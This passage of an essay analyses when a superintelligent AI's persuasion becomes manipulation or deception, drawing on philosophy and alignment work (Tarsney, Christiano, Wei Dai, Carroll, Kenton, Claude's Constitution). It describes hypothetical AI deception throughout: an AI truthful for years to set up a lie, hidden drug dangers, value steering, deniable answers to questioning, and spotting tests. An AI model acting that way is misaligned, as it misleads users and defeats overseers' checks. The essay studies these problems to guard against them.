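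Economists distinguish unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a product with an ingredient that might be harmful. Some consumers know about the ingredient but not how much of it the product contains or whether it is dangerous. Others don't know that it exists. If the company doesn't mention the ingredient, only the consumers who already know about it can ask why. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that careful reasoning leads to full disclosure when everyone is aware of everything that matters, but that this can fail when some people aren't.

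In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) tested the idea with people playing buyers and sellers of goods whose quality had two dimensions. In one version of the experiment, buyers knew about both dimensions but not how good the product was on either. In the other, they didn't know that the second dimension existed. The theory predicts full disclosure only in the first version, and the results fit. But on closer analysis, Li and Schipper found that the difference arose because some sellers naively mentioned the second dimension and confused the buyers, not because sellers cleverly kept quiet about it.

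So the experiment supports the theory less than it first appears to. It also reveals a difficulty for an honest speaker, since people may not understand something they are hearing about for the first time. They may also wonder why the speaker brought it up, which Heifetz and colleagues treat as a normal part of reasoning in these situations.

Competition might help. Heifetz and colleagues describe related work by Schipper and Woo on elections, in which competition and negative campaigning affect how much voters learn. A rival has a reason to mention whatever a candidate would rather not discuss. A second superintelligence with opposing aims could likewise tell the woman what the first left out about her drug, if the two didn't cooperate and she could follow the dispute.

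She could also ask, "Do you know anything else that would change my mind?" She doesn't need to imagine the missing fact to ask this, and if the AI can't lie, an evasive answer is evidence that it is withholding something, so much of the disclosure result still holds. But a superintelligence would nearly always have to answer yes, because it would almost certainly know some true fact that would lead her to the wrong conclusion.

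### Withholding evidence from an honest argument

Most people would want a speaker to tell them facts that could correct their beliefs. It is less obvious that a speaker should volunteer true facts that would mislead them. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses this with the example of Anna, who is strongly pro-choice and is trying to persuade Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her view, but she leaves them out because she thinks they aren't a good reason to doubt it.

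In Breakey's example of rational manipulation, Anna gives Bob good arguments for a conclusion she sincerely believes. But she deliberately withholds something because it might persuade him otherwise, and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. Her strategy fails Breakey's "sunlight test" because it works only if Bob doesn't know about it.

According to Breakey, Anna could wrong Bob in this way even if she were never mistaken. Superior reasoning doesn't give anyone the right to direct other people's thinking. In practice, Bob's new belief is also fragile, because he may later come across the missing facts and not know how to answer them. He doesn't learn why those facts are misleading, and if he finds out what Anna did, he will probably trust her less.

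This directly challenges a superintelligence that leaves out misleading truths for people's own good. But it doesn't support the strong claim, because Breakey doesn't count much ordinary selection as manipulation. A speaker who runs out of time for a counterargument isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is one who skips evidence the listener already knows. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers expect salespeople to promote their products. Breakey also accepts that adults may leave things out when they teach children, partly because the children should later be able to judge whether this was appropriate.

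A superintelligence's listeners would not have time to hear every true fact that might mislead them, and hearing so many facts might itself confuse or persuade them. The superintelligence could instead say that some true facts seem to count against its conclusion, describe the most important ones, explain why it thinks they are misleading, and offer to share the rest. This would pass the sunlight test and take less of the listeners' time.

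The philosopher Stephen John makes the best case for withholding information. He argues that most people have an idealized picture of science, so when they learn about normal practices, such as leaving out certain data sets, they wrongly start to doubt well-established findings like global warming. Experts may therefore have good reason to keep quiet about how science works. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as things to manage. John's argument is also arguably strongest when explaining doesn't work. A superintelligence should be much better than climate scientists at explaining why a practice is normal, so it would have less excuse for hiding it.

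Breakey seems too generous about framing. On Breakey's account, Anna may put her strongest points first and focus the argument on them without rationally manipulating Bob, although the framing can be wrong for other reasons. She may not bury a fact in the small print to suppress it. This line is reasonable when people persuade each other. But a speaker who could take Bob from 50% to 88% by framing alone would not need to withhold anything, and it would be odd to object to the omission and not to the framing. The sunlight test applies to both. If Bob would object on learning how someone had arranged the facts, it matters little that none were left out.

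### Good reasons used for another purpose

Gorin argues that people can manipulate others using nothing but good reasons. In one example, Candidate Green is running for president, and all she cares about is cutting greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on this, so she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters. She then adopts the most popular positions on everything except emissions, whether or not she agrees with them. She argues for them persuasively and wins. Once in office, she aggressively pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose.

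Gorin also supposes that the popular policies really were the best ones. In that case, the voters had good reasons to support the candidate's platform, understood those reasons and acted on them. Gorin still thinks the candidate manipulated them, because she chose her arguments for their effect and would have used different ones if the polls had been different.

Her case is more convincing than that of Klenk's politician, who doesn't care about the good cause he argues for. Green has a plan that her voters would dislike, and she needs them not to realize how much it matters to her. But this also suggests that the problem with her campaign is what she left out, not her good arguments. Suppose she had told voters at every rally that emissions were her only real concern and that she had taken her other positions from the polls. Some would still have voted for her because they liked those positions,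 and it is hard to see how she would have manipulated them. Even so, Breakey might not call her actual campaign rational manipulation, since voters expect politicians to be selective.

Another of Gorin's cases is closer to what an AI might do. A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months, and he needs her to trust him by then. Until then he gives her sensible advice, makes sound arguments and says only things that are true and easy to check. But he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. His friend has no false beliefs about anything they discussed. Yet if she later read his diary, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her the whole time.

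Here, too, the man hides something his friend would want to know. But she couldn't have discovered it by checking what he told her, since an honest friend might have said the same things. A superintelligence could be truthful and helpful for years for the same reason as the man, and nobody could tell it from an honest one by examining its statements.

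## Can what people would accept on reflection separate guidance from manipulation?

If nobody can tell an honest AI from a patient liar by examining its statements, it may help to look at how those statements affect people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define rational persuasion partly by whether people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. But people who have just heard a persuasive speech usually endorse its claims, whatever methods the speaker used. A useful test has to check whether they would still endorse those claims after learning more and thinking for longer.

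### Tarsney's definitions

Tarsney turns this idea into a standard for AI. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question when she has been presented with all the publicly available information that bears on it and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. An AI's statement is deceptive about the question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in those conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behavior further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

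These conditions are deliberately modest. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person draws the right conclusions from what she reads, or even that she reasons well. Researchers could put real people in something close to semi-ideal conditions and see what they conclude. If the standard were a perfectly rational person who knew everything, researchers would have to guess what that person would think, and their guesses might simply reflect the opinions of AI companies or regulators.

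Tarsney's test includes the word "endorse" because informed people sometimes have different reasons to act than their uninformed selves would. A woman who had already read everything about her illness might not need to see a specialist, but she would still advise her uninformed self to see one, and the test relies on that advice.

"Further" also needs explaining. Suppose a man thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge is unsafe, and would say 60% after reading every inspection report. A statement that lowers his estimate to 20% is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 95%, because that moves him from 30 points away from 60% to 35. But any statement that leaves him between 30% and 90% is not deceptive by this definition, so a speaker who could predict him well would have a lot of room to choose his estimate for him.

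Saying nothing also passes the test, because it leaves him where he was. In step 2 of the argument, silence counts as one more answer, but on Tarsney's definitions a superintelligence can always avoid manipulating someone, at least by staying silent.

Tarsney wouldn't hold people to this standard. We let lawyers sound more confident than they are and advertisers show products at their best. Everyone expects this, and people are similar enough in intelligence that mild deception does limited harm. But an AI could write a different message for each of millions of people and might mislead them without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to trust AI so much that they stop checking what it tells them. Tarsney says he relies on navigation apps so blindly that they could easily route him past particular billboards.

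In one of his examples, a car company advertises that its car won a safety award, but doesn't mention that a rival's car won an award from a more credible organization. An AI sends this advertisement to a woman who cares mostly about safety and was about to buy the rival's car, and she switches. If she had read everything available, she would have bought the rival's car. By his test, the message is therefore both deceptive and manipulative, even though every word of it is true.

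Now suppose the AI tells her about both awards and explains why one organization is more credible. She buys the rival's car, as she would have done on reflection, so the message passes the test. It would pass even if the rival had paid for the message, because the test doesn't depend on the AI's aims.

### Good results and private knowledge

Tarsney's definitions don't always match ordinary usage. If Tonya would endorse staying away from her abusive partner, the tactic Irving used to keep her away doesn't count as manipulation under these definitions, although it still seems manipulative. Tarsney could accept this, since he is proposing a standard for AI, not analyzing the everyday word. Any lie Irving told her would still count as deceptive about its subject.

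A bigger problem, at least for a superintelligence, is that the test uses only publicly available information. Gorin's patient liar recorded his plan in a diary. The plan wasn't in any public record, so his friend would have trusted him even in semi-ideal conditions. Similarly, a superintelligence might know that a drug had a danger no human had discovered and still tell a patient it was safe. She would believe this just as firmly after reading every published study, so the lie would pass the test.

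The test can also classify a true statement as deceptive. In 1980, someone who had read everything about stomach ulcers would probably have blamed them on acid and stress. If a superintelligence had told people then that bacteria cause many ulcers, it would have moved them away from that view, so its statement would count as deceptive on Tarsney's definition. Requiring the AI to publish its evidence could fix this, because people would then consider that evidence on reflection, and it seems like a good rule anyway. But an AI that can publish without limit can also change what people find when they look something up, and so change what they would accept on reflection.

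Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's include fairly simple, less dangerous kinds of deception and don't single out the strategic kind, in which an AI wants someone to believe something it thinks is false. On Tarsney's definition, a chatbot that confidently repeats a mistake is deceptive. That may be a good reason to have a separate word for scheming, but a patient who acts on the mistake is just as badly off whether or not the chatbot was scheming.

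### Tarsney's safeguards

The direct way to apply the test would be to compare people's beliefs before and after talking to an AI with what they conclude after long study. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and companies can cheaply make many variants of each model.

He therefore proposes training other AI systems to do most of the checking. These "defensive systems" would add context to misleading statements. For example, a note under the car advertisement might mention the rival's award. For each generation of AI, developers could find out what people conclude about a sample of questions after long study. They could then reward the defensive systems for notes that move readers toward those conclusions.

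He also proposes "extreme transparency". Everything an AI writes would carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full output before anyone edited it. Readers could then see if a political campaign had asked for a misleading message, or had cut the qualifications out of an honest one.

Tarsney argues that defensive systems could help even against a more capable AI, because it is generally easier to lead people toward what they would believe on reflection than away from it, and because a liar has to keep its lies consistent. The experiments on conspiracy theories give this argument mixed support. Truth had little advantage over lies within one conversation, but a later correction, of the kind defensive systems would make, more than reversed the lies' effect.

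Tarsney concedes that a hostile AI might need to deceive people only once or twice to do great damage. He would therefore also use defensive systems to test AI systems before release, with full access to the systems they test.

### Would the person have changed without the AI?

Max Harms's do-nothing baseline doesn't require anyone to work out what people would conclude on reflection. In Harms's formula, an AI's score is the power it gives people to act on their values, multiplied by how similar those values are to what they would have been without the AI. An AI that made someone very powerful by rewriting what they cared about would still get a low score.

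The baseline covers what people value for its own sake, not their plans. In a comment on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Harms explains that the AI could tell someone a store was closed, which would only change where they went, but shouldn't make them care more about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. This partly answers Byrnes's complaint that plain facts can change what people want. But someone who learns how much pigs can feel may also start to care more about them, and it is hard to say whether that is a new value or an old one applied to a new fact.

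The rule discourages even welcome changes, such as those that come from discussing the history of philosophy, and it could also stop an AI from protecting anyone. Suppose a cult is recruiting a man, and he asks his AI to help him resist. He would adopt the cult's values if the AI did nothing, so helping him would move him away from the baseline. Harms admits that the rule might even lead an AI to manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have manipulated them.

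A partial remedy is to compare the man with how he would be if the AI paused for only a minute. The cult couldn't change his values much in that time, so the AI would be free to help him. But an AI that changed his values very slightly every minute might also get a good score each time.

### Whose approval counts?

A person may judge a change in their values differently before and after it happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for deciding whose judgment an AI should follow. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 now, but would score it at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

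If an AI adds up Bob's scores from each step, converting him loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so it does best by converting him when there are three or more steps. The table gives six of the eight rules and a problem with each.

| Whose judgment counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| Bob at the start | If he already believes in conspiracy theories, the AI will keep him that way. |
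| Bob at each moment | The AI may convert him because he will enjoy the results later. |
| Bob at the end | The AI may use any method that leaves him satisfied. |
| Bob as he would have become without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on what he would have become. |
| An ideal Bob | Someone has to decide which Bob is ideal. |
| Every Bob he could become | The AI may have to do nothing, because they disagree. |

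Asking Bob at the end is clearly the worst of these. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would describe the process as "seeing the light". Byrnes suggests judging an influence in advance instead. Many people already do this with heroin, refusing it even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more.

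But people can also misjudge an influence in advance. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who hears about it might call it brainwashing and refuse to read it. If he did read it, he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. If his disapproval in advance settled the matter, nobody could legitimately argue him out of his altruism, however good their arguments were.

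Asking whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion doesn't help. The novel would pass this test because it works through what it says about egoism, but the altruist could still reasonably wonder whether it had misled him.

Tarsney's test avoids the crudest version of the brainwashing problem because Bob would have to be satisfied and also keep his beliefs after seeing the evidence against them. But it is unclear which version of Bob would do the reflecting. If it is Bob as he is today, an AI that has talked to him for years has already helped shape the standard used to judge its influence.

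Wei Dai and Paul Christiano disagreed about a similar problem in the comments on Armstrong's essay. Christiano thought an AI should answer to its current user and change the user's values only in ways the user wants. Wei Dai worried that small errors could add up, with nothing to pull the user back toward his original values. The user might also have no clear idea how he wants his values to change, which would leave the choice to the AI.

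Christiano replied that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties may have done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they didn't endorse. That is plausible for the AI he had in mind, which tries to limit such changes, but it is less reassuring about an AI that doesn't.

### Does reflection lead anywhere in particular?

Outcome tests also assume that reflection would lead a person to some definite view. Carlsmith doubts this, because people have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions rather than a stored list of true values, and there may be many ways to sort it out. He also finds no natural place for the reflection to stop, since one could imagine ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, but also a hundred copies, or a billion years.

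More reflection can also make the result harder to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something Carlsmith can't understand. This version admits that the mirrors probably wouldn't be conscious, but says it would be a ridiculous mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith isn't sure whether to believe him. Tarsney's conditions have an advantage here, because someone with a pile of documents and a few free months is still recognizably herself, though she will also still make human mistakes.

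What someone would accept on reflection may depend on the order in which she learns things. A respondent to Byrnes's essay gives an example about how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs, in which each experience has half the effect of the one before. Suppose her score runs from −1 (only dogs matter) to 1 (only cats matter). She starts at 0 and has three experiences that favor cats and three that favor dogs. If the cat experiences come first, they add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the dog experiences then subtract 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64, and she ends up at about 0.77. If the dog experiences come first, she ends up at about −0.77.

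An AI that talks to her chooses the order of the material, but in a test, researchers could give many people the same material in random orders. In this example, their average score would be close to 0.

The respondent describes a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Under it, an AI would act only if the person's possible future selves approved on the whole, including the selves that would exist if the AI acted differently, so a few selves it had brainwashed couldn't outvote the rest. The respondent grants that the result depends on how much weight each self gets. He also expects the method to fail for very superintelligent AI if only future humans do the judging.

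### Does the AI have to know what people truly value?

Armstrong thinks outcome tests require too much of the AI, because it would have to know what people should value. He asks why an AI that could work that out shouldn't be made to pursue those values directly. Avoiding manipulation would then be part of the problem of working out human values rather than a way around it.

He allows that the AI might not need every detail. It could know how a person's values should depend on evidence it hasn't seen. For example, it could know that the person should value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what the safe contains. But he thinks the AI would still have to do almost all the work of figuring out what the person should value.

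This seems right about deciding between two complete sets of values, but too strong as a general conclusion. We can check whether an advertisement misled a car buyer about safety without knowing what she ultimately values. Even when influence changes someone's values, we can often recognize a bad result without knowing the best one, as when a cult teaches its members to hate their families.

Armstrong's question about pursuing people's values directly also has an answer. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical versions of ourselves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. If he is right, even an AI that has worked out where someone's reflection would lead has a reason to let her reflect for herself.

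### A range of acceptable outcomes

Armstrong mentions that an AI could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single correct one. Carlsmith expects the people he could become through reflection to agree on some things. He thinks few of them, for example, would want to maximize the amount of helium in the universe. An AI that turned someone into a helium maximizer would therefore almost certainly have manipulated them, even if nobody could say exactly what that person should have valued.

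This deals with extreme cases, but the limits of the range are harder to set. The strictest rule that Carroll and colleagues consider requires every person Bob could become to rate the AI's behavior at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule gives the right answer about conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now objects to them, so the AI leaves him alone.

But Carroll and colleagues point out that an influence that seems desirable can produce the same scores. Suppose a boy hates piano lessons and would score them at −100, but would score them at +100 once he had learned to play. The rule would forbid the lessons too. Since the scores are identical, no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the piano teacher from the AI that converts Bob.

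A looser rule gives the AI too much freedom. Suppose that after long reflection about half of a group would be altruists and half would be egoists, so both views are within the range. An AI could turn all of them into egoists without leading anyone outside that range, but it would still have made the choice for them, much as Armstrong's adviser could choose the billionaire's charity.

Comparing large groups of people might reveal this kind of steering. Researchers could give 1,000 people the arguments for and against egoism, in random orders and with plenty of time, and find that about 500 became egoists. If 950 out of 1,000 similar people became egoists after talking to the AI, the AI would probably be steering them, even if each conversation looked fair.

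The comparison would be less informative about factual questions, where the AI might just have better evidence. It also couldn't show whether the AI had steered any particular egoist, since she might have become one anyway.

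## Does it depend on what the AI is trying to do?

If 950 out of 1,000 people became egoists after talking to an AI, the AI might have set out to convert them, or it might have tried to explain egoism fairly and done it badly. Many people would say the AI manipulated them only if it set out to convert them. If they are right, that counts against the claim that any influence by a vastly smarter mind is manipulation, because a superintelligence could foresee what people will conclude without aiming at it.

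### Manipulating someone without meaning to

Most philosophers think a manipulator has to be aiming at something, but they disagree about what. In a 1992 proposal quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say influence becomes manipulative when the influencer mainly wants to get someone's assent by pressure and no longer wants to convince them in good faith. The political theorist Keith Dowding looks at sincerity instead. Under his ideal conditions for democratic persuasion, speakers appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. That seems too strict for an AI, which could then never point out to a Catholic what follows from her faith, even if it said openly that it didn't share it.

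Few manipulators think they are manipulating anyone. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate without being aware of any intention to. It is enough, on her view, that they want someone to do something and are reckless about how they get them to do it. Manne, in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who neglect her. Joan thinks she is being generous, but the presents make her relatives feel guilty, and that seems to be why she buys them.

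Like Joan, an AI might sincerely describe its aim and be wrong, because its description of itself needn't match the process that selects its words.

Michael Klenk's definition doesn't depend on what manipulators believe about themselves. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, he says that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. The manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed none. Klenk first called this "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he changed the word because it suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan very carefully.

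By this definition, parents manipulate a small child when they choose whichever method gets the child's coat on fastest, even if the child has good reasons to wear it. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

Under this definition, whether a superintelligence is manipulating someone depends on how it chooses its words. It is manipulating if it ranks thousands of phrasings by how likely they are to convince the listener, even if the top-ranked one is a sound argument, but not if it ranks them by how well they show the listener the relevant reasons. The definition is less clear about an AI that gives some weight to both, as most human persuaders probably do.

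### Can a machine manipulate anyone?

Some people doubt that machines have intentions. If they are right, and manipulation requires an intention, a social media feed that keeps people scrolling might manipulate them only in the loose sense that a satnav "wants" its driver to turn left. Or the feed might not manipulate them at all, and the manipulator would be the company that built it.

In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors prefer to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, so that machines can literally manipulate people. They admit that this causes a problem. In one of their examples, somebody makes Daniel suddenly want to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that someone can find a definition that covers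 the feed but not this person. If nobody can, they say, we may have to admit that we don't know what we mean when we call machines manipulative.

*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests one possible requirement for manipulation, which is that the influence not be accidental. This would rule out the person who upsets Daniel by accident, but not a feed's hold on its users if engineers kept adjusting the feed until people stayed longer.

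Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, make a similar idea more precise. They call an AI's message manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the AI, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

- the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief
- the AI put the person under pressure by imposing a cost for refusing

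"Benefit" here means a better score on the AI's training objective, or progress toward a goal that researchers infer from the AI's behavior in unfamiliar situations. Requiring a benefit separates manipulation from error, since a false statement that gains the AI nothing is just a mistake.

Wei Dai's honest AI has a biased moral philosophy that leads its user to a wrong conclusion. Under this definition, whether its message is manipulative depends on how it was trained. If it was rewarded for high user ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that convince them, then the message is manipulative, however sincere the AI is. If its reward had nothing to do with convincing anyone, it has only made a mistake. The definition therefore identifies something developers can change, namely what training rewards, which a definition based on sincerity doesn't.

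Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad. It can cover jokes that briefly mislead the listener, stories with plot twists, and graphic warnings about smoking. They accept this because they would rather know about every such case than miss some. That makes sense for a safety check, but an AI can meet the definition without having done anything wrong.

The dispute over whether machines have intentions matters less for a superintelligence than for a social media feed. A system that can plan a conversation to get a particular result has the kind of aim these definitions require, whether or not it is conscious, though it is harder to find out what that aim is.

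### Asking the AI what it wants

In his reply to Armstrong, Paul Christiano says that if he were asked in advance whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. So he suggests asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants him to believe X, he can tell it that he doesn't want this kind of influence, and a corrigible AI will stop.

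The AI could lie, but Christiano would then ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. To avoid being caught, the AI would have to construct an elaborate set of consistent lies, which is a far more blatant failure than a slanted choice of words. He hopes that such questioning would leave no borderline cases, because an AI would either be behaving corrigibly or working hard to deceive its user. He thinks the test could serve as a definition even if people rarely carried it out in full.

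This is a good reply to the weak claim because it replaces the vague boundary between guidance and manipulation with a sharper one between honesty and lying. It is less useful for catching a liar. A superintelligence could probably keep its story consistent for longer than anyone could question it, and Kenton and colleagues say that asking isn't enough because we won't know whether to trust the answer.

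In reply, Wei Dai gave the example of an honest AI that passes all of Christiano's questions because it has nothing to hide, but whose user still ends up with a wrong belief or value.

Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that an AI doesn't need to be perfectly corrigible to start with. An AI with only a rough idea of what its user wants will still know that the user would like it to have a better one, so it will help correct its own errors. He calls this a "basin of attraction", because an AI that starts close enough will tend to move closer. Wei Dai also questioned this idea, asking which user the AI would be moving toward. If it is the user before the conversation, nothing pulls the AI back to the user's old view once it has talked him out of it. If it is the user as he is now, the AI can change what it is moving toward by changing his mind.

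Christiano replied that he meant the current user, and agreed that the basin can move. He was aiming for an AI that leaves people no worse off than if they had reflected without it, not one that rules out moral mistakes. He added that the AI could follow this reasoning too and be careful about irreversible commitments.

Wei Dai answered that he worried about small errors adding up. How much they add up depends on whether they are random or consistent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each conversation moves a man's values by 0.1 units in a direction he wouldn't have chosen. If the direction is random, 400 conversations will typically leave him about 2 units from where he would have been. But an AI with a biased view of ethics makes the same mistake every time, which would leave him 40 units away. If something also undid a tenth of the accumulated drift after each conversation, he would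 never get more than 1 unit away. An AI that answers only to the current user has no reason to correct the drift in this way. Restoring his original values would also undo changes he was glad of, which is the problem with comparing people to how they would have been without the AI.

Wei Dai also doubted that caution about values would work well while everything else was changing quickly. Christiano agreed that these were real problems but considered them less urgent than making AI corrigible.

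Christiano's own concerns give a reason to take Wei Dai's more seriously. Christiano worries that AI will be especially good at tasks with rapid feedback. Persuasion is one of these, since the listener agrees or doesn't within minutes, while a mistake in moral philosophy might not come to light for centuries. So ordinary training could easily produce an AI that is better at persuasion than at philosophy, which is what Wei Dai fears.

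Armstrong had a different complaint. He thought Christiano's test was the best version of corrigibility he had seen, but that a manipulative AI could pass it by telling the truth. For example, if asked what it wanted from the conversation about the will, the AI could say that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. This answer fits Gregory Whitfield's account, on which manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable.

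It would help if the billionaire asked a narrower question, such as "Which grandnephew do you expect me to favor after seeing these photographs? Would you have chosen different photographs if you had expected me to favor someone else?" An AI that answered falsely would be lying, and Christiano's test is supposed to expose that kind of failure.

Another commenter said that the charity adviser has an ulterior motive if it stresses administrative costs because this makes charities easier for it to compare, but is trying to help if it does so because the billionaire is frugal. Ideally, the commenter added, the adviser would describe all the approaches that might convince him and ask which he would endorse. This seems better than a representative selection in that case, although the billionaire would still have to rely on the adviser's descriptions.

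### Informing people without caring what they conclude

Developers could try to build an AI that has no preference about what people end up deciding, instead of checking it for a bad motive. Byrnes found this proposal appealing but rejected it. Such an AI could still know exactly what the listener would decide, but it would be indifferent as long as this knowledge didn't affect what it said.

Researchers could test whether an AI cares which conclusion people reach by giving it two simulated listeners who need the same explanation but would draw opposite conclusions from it. An indifferent AI would give both the same explanation. If it adjusted the explanation only for the listener heading toward one conclusion, it would evidently prefer the other conclusion. Researchers can run an AI thousands of times from the same starting point, so they could get much better evidence about its aims than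 anyone has about a politician's. The main weakness is that a superintelligence might recognize the test.

A game show illustrates Byrnes's doubt that an indifferent AI could explain anything difficult. A car is behind one of three doors, and a player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let the player switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but people often insist that it makes no difference.

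An AI that didn't care what the player ended up believing could state the answer and stop. An AI helping her see why the answer is right would be trying to change her beliefs the whole time. It would have to find out what she was thinking, since she might assume, for instance, that the host opened a door at random. If its first explanation failed, it might try again with a hundred doors, of which the host opens ninety-eight.

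Byrnes wants AI to do this with much more important subjects, including how to make AI safe. He adds that beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that cares about what people believe will also affect what they want.

He also considers making an AI bad at influencing people, like a brilliant but socially clueless engineer. He doubts this would last, because a competent superintelligence would work out what it was missing. Such an AI would also presumably be a poor teacher.

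### Aiming at understanding

A good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, but doesn't have to care which conclusion they reach. A philosophy lecturer can give full marks to a student who explains utilitarianism perfectly and then rejects it. Similarly, an AI could aim for people to be able to state the main arguments in their own words, answer new questions about them and say what would change their minds, without preferring that they reach any particular conclusion.

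In the game-show problem, the AI's aim makes little practical difference, because anyone who fully understands the argument will accept it. The influence seems harmless, since the argument itself convinces them. The aim matters more for questions such as whether to change careers or become an egoist, where two people can understand everything and still disagree.

The rule looks too strict for some plain facts. A doctor who finds that a mole is cancerous wants her patient to believe it, not just to understand the evidence for it, and nobody would call that manipulation. If the biopsy had been clear, she would have wanted him to believe that instead, and she is willing to show him the result. So trying to convince someone of a conclusion seems acceptable when the speaker chose that conclusion because of the evidence and doesn't hide evidence against it.

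Wei Dai's honest AI meets that condition too, because it believes the evidence is on its side. Its bias could also affect how it judges understanding. People who are sure of something often think that anyone who disagrees hasn't understood. The AI might sincerely keep explaining until its user agreed, and treat his agreement as a sign that he understood.

A partial remedy is to have people on both sides mark the user's summary of the arguments. If a well-informed egoist and a well-informed opponent of egoism both accept it, the AI should stop explaining, whatever the user has concluded. This check would also reveal whether the AI had left out the opponent's best argument. It wouldn't help if the subject were too hard for either marker, or if both shared the AI's mistake.

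So the middle position answers Byrnes's objection about explanation but doesn't solve his practical problem. He is looking for a motivation that developers could reliably build into an AI, and a fair test of understanding is easier to describe than to turn into a training method.

### Would the AI be willing to say what it is doing?

Anthropic has written a standard of this kind for its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, describes manipulation as an attempt to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant.

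Claude mostly has to use its own judgment to decide what counts as "illegitimate". Askell and colleagues intend this because they generally prefer judgment to strict rules, which often don't cover new situations. They acknowledge that the boundary can get ethically complicated, and that it will matter more as AI's advantage over people in knowledge and reasoning grows.

Their rule of thumb is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out, this is "a red flag for manipulation".

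Like Breakey's sunlight test, this test works well against influence that relies on secrecy. It flags the valet who puts bad photographs of one grandnephew on top, the doctor who picks the death rate to get a refusal, and the man who gives honest advice for two months so that his friend will believe a lie. None of them could comfortably explain what they were doing, even though all of them could avoid saying anything false. The test will also raise false alarms, for example about someone planning a surprise party, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

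Open manipulation is harder to identify. In an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He thinks she should feel guilty and doesn't hide it, and she cancels the trip. In Klenk's own example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows why she sees more ads for baby products as she approaches thirty. She hadn't planned to have children and tries to ignore the ads, but she starts to doubt her decision.

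An AI could likewise announce that it was about to flatter someone, and the flattery might still work. Klenk also warns against relying on people to see through such influence. If manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulation once the buyer spotted it, and a buyer who missed it might seem partly to blame. Governments might then educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. With a superintelligence, that would leave people, the weaker party, with most of the responsibility for protecting themselves.

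Disclosing an AI's methods to each person privately may not be enough either. Klenk cites a wartime case described by Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The propagandists knew these soldiers would see through the promise, but hoped white soldiers wouldn't realize this and would stop trusting the Black soldiers. The army withdrew the Black units, although their soldiers were never fooled. An AI that talks to millions of people separately could influence what each of them thinks the others believe, so it would sometimes have to disclose its methods publicly.

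The rule of thumb also depends on the AI's conscience and the listener's reactions. Byrnes observes that skilled influencers call what they do "counsel", which suggests that an AI might be comfortable explaining influence it shouldn't use. An AI that had talked to someone for years might also have taught them not to mind such influence.

It would be safer to ask people whom the AI hasn't influenced. Kenton and colleagues suggest something like this for training. Human feedback can discourage manipulative language only if the raters aren't being fooled themselves, so someone outside the conversation could do the rating.

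### Why banned techniques lead to new ones

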